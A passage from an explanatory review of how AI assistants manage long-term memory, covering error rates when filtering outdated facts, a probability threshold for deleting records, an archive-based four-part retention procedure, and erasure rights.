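At a 40% error rate, wrongly keeping outdated facts still left a gain of 10.7 points, while wrongly removing current facts turned the gain into a loss of 3.3 points.

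Keeping everything and adding labels raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 15.7 points when the labels were right, but lowered it by 11.8 points when many were wrong, because the model followed the misleading labels. Vinayaka recommends checking the labels on similar data first, and keeping everything unlabelled if no such check is possible. A system that chose between removal and keeping everything after such a check scored 65.5%, only slightly above always removing (64.1%) but well above never removing (56.9%).

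These tests measured only accuracy, and real systems don't make errors at random. In the paper's example, the unlabelled list leaves out the dates, so some of the benefit of filtering might disappear if the list included them.

The result still suggests a useful rule. Suppose p is the probability that a record is out of date, K is the harm from keeping it if it is, and D is the harm from deleting it if it isn't. Deletion is worthwhile only if p × K is greater than (1 − p) × D, so p must exceed D / (D + K). If the two harms are equal, as they might be for a seat preference, the system should delete the record when it is more than 50% sure that the record is out of date. If losing the medical instruction would do 50 times as much harm as keeping it too long, the system should be more than 98% sure before deleting it.

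### An archive outside routine decisions

Moving a record to an archive makes D smaller, because the system can recover from a mistake. RobD, Lam and colleagues, and Li and Li all propose some version of this. Combined with the other policies, it gives a procedure with four parts:

1. Save every original record in a log that the agent can't edit.
2. Pin standing instructions until the user withdraws them or they expire.
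3. When a new record replaces an old one, stop using the old one for questions about the present.
4. Let the remaining records fade in the search rankings, without deleting them from the log.

The second part keeps the medical instruction in effect, the third stops the assistant from using the former employer's name, and the fourth lets the seat preference fade if she stops flying. None of these studies tested all four parts together.

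The system has to pin the instruction because an ordinary search could miss it. Zerhoudi and colleagues mixed 33 passages of a shop's policies with 1,000 scientific documents and searched for the rules that applied to each of 50 requests. A standard search put 67% of those rules in its top 20 results. Adding the applicable rules first raised that share to 96%, although the software needed topic labels to identify them.

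Developers also have to decide when the agent may open the archive. If it can do so for any loosely related question, the old records will be back in routine use. But the agent may miss something it needs if only a supervisor can open the archive, much as PersistBench's strict similarity threshold blocked most of the helpful memories. Li and Li's system opens it when a question is about the past. Supervisors would need broader access, because they may be looking for something the agent didn't report.

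If someone is entitled to have a record erased, the system should delete it rather than archive it. If the user asks the assistant to delete her medical history and the system only archives it, a thief could still steal it. The system should also delete any summaries and notes made from the history, even though supervisors will then be unable to check how the assistant used it.
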